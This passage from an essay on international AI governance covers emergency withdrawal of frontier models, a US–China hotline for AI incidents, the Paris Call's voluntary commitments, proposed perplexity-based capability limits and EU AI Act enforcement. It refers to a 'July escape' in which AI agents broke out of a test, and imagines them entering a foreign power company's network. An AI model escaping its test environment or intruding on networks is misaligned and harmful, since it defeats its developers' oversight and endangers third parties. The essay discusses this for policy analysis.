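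Governments elsewhere could ban those models but had no authority to keep them available. A foreign ministry or hospital that had built its work around one of them would have had to find a replacement for 19 days, and its government had no vote in the decision and no agreed way to appeal it. Such a country has to choose between decisions made in Washington and decisions in which it might have a small say.

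Other suppliers reduce the dependence. Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools had more restrictions. But a country that switches from an American supplier to a Chinese one still depends on a foreign government's permission. For this reason, the Oxford blueprint for bridge powers proposes that such countries build their own models.

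Supporters of national regulation can draw a different lesson from June, when the United States quickly stopped the distribution of two frontier models without an international council, inspectors or a treaty. An agency that certified national regulators would depend on governments being able to do this. The United States showed that it can, but also that it can act without consulting anyone else, and nothing obliges it to act when a model endangers foreigners more than Americans.

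### The US–China channel for AI incidents

The day after the Security Council meeting, Xi met Trump at the White House and said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. The two governments agreed to set up a hotline to alert each other to high-risk AI incidents. Before the summit, they had discussed a system that would cover incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Trump said the leaders had not spent much time on the subject.

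The hotline could be useful in a case like the July escape. If an American company's agents broke out of a test and entered the network of a Chinese power company, Beijing might conclude that the US government was attacking China. A prompt warning could prevent retaliation and help the Chinese company find the intruder. Both sides benefit from such warnings even if they distrust each other, just as the United States and the Soviet Union benefited from the hotline they set up after the Cuban missile crisis.

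Neither government will learn much about the other's frontier programme from the arrangement, because each decides what to report and neither has agreed to inspections. A government might hesitate to admit that a dangerous model had escaped, particularly if the report would reveal what the model could do. The arrangement therefore transfers no authority and falls short of even the first step on the scale, at which an outside body would establish the facts.

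The hotline is a small first step on the gradual route to a halt that Scher and colleagues propose. The Soviet and American governments opened a hotline in 1963 and signed their first agreement limiting nuclear missiles in 1972. But the hotline was only one of many reasons for that agreement, and most hotlines lead to no such agreement.

### Promises that companies make themselves

In November President Macron of France brought together a smaller group of governments, along with companies. The resulting declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), appeared on 9 November and describes the Call for Control as part of its groundwork. The first signatories included the leaders of France, Canada, Norway, Finland, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) also names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft,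 Mistral, Cohere and Hugging Face.

The signatories promised to develop a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, to hold everyone involved in AI accountable, and to share information and early warnings about serious cyber incidents and losses of control. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* describes a planned public repository of risk assessments in a standard format. This would let people compare models from different companies, which is difficult when each company chooses its own tests and reporting format.

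*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that companies also promised shutdown mechanisms. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the declaration lacks enforcement power. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, supported what the text asks for but said it would never work without regulators to follow it up. The promises the 16 companies made in Seoul were also voluntary. Under the Paris Call, each company still decides when to use its shutdown mechanism.

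The declaration brings American developers into an arrangement that their government has not joined. This might spread good testing methods, and a later agency could adopt the common standards. But if the US government told an American company to ignore a promise the company had made in Paris, it would have to obey American law.

Three weeks later, OpenAI leaders Altman and Greg Brockman made a more demanding proposal. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Before going past each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

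OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads a passage of *N* words and, before each word, gives the word that actually comes next a probability *p*. Then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*)

where the last probability, *p*ₙ, belongs to the *N*th word. A model that always gives the right word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. If it improves to 1/4, its perplexity falls to 4. Developers already track a version of this number throughout training, so they could see a model approaching a limit before they released it.

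A limit on perplexity would not weaken much as algorithms improved, unlike a limit on FLOP, because a more capable model usually has a lower perplexity however little compute it used. On 4 December Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate and published the company's own figures, but argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also warned that such a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. This training can make a model much better at hacking or research without improving its ability to predict ordinary text.

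Companies could adopt such limits sooner than states could ratify a treaty, but each would lose business if its competitors cheated or refused to join. An outside body would have to check the measurements and decide whether the safeguards were adequate. It might also have to reassure competition authorities, who normally object when rivals agree to hold back their products. An agreement between companies would therefore still need something like a watchdog agency.

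### The authority Europe has transferred

The clearest transfer of authority over frontier AI so far is inside the EU. Its 27 member states have given the European Commission the job of supervising general-purpose models under the AI Act, and the Commission has had its full enforcement powers since August 2026. It can demand documents from a developer, test a model, and order the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. National governments cannot veto the Commission's decision, although the developer can challenge it in the EU's court.

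This is full delegation, including the power to forbid a product, but it does not cover everything the agency's supporters want. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The Commission can keep a dangerous model out of Europe, but it cannot stop an American or Chinese company from training the model and using it at home. It also has no power to verify whether the United States and China are keeping an agreement with each other.

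Europe's governments gave the job of regulating AI to the EU, which already supervised competition, trade and much else, rather than to a new AI-only authority. The EU has a court to settle disputes and a market that few developers want to lose. Outside the EU, no government has agreed to let an international body inspect a frontier developer, license a model or stop a training run.
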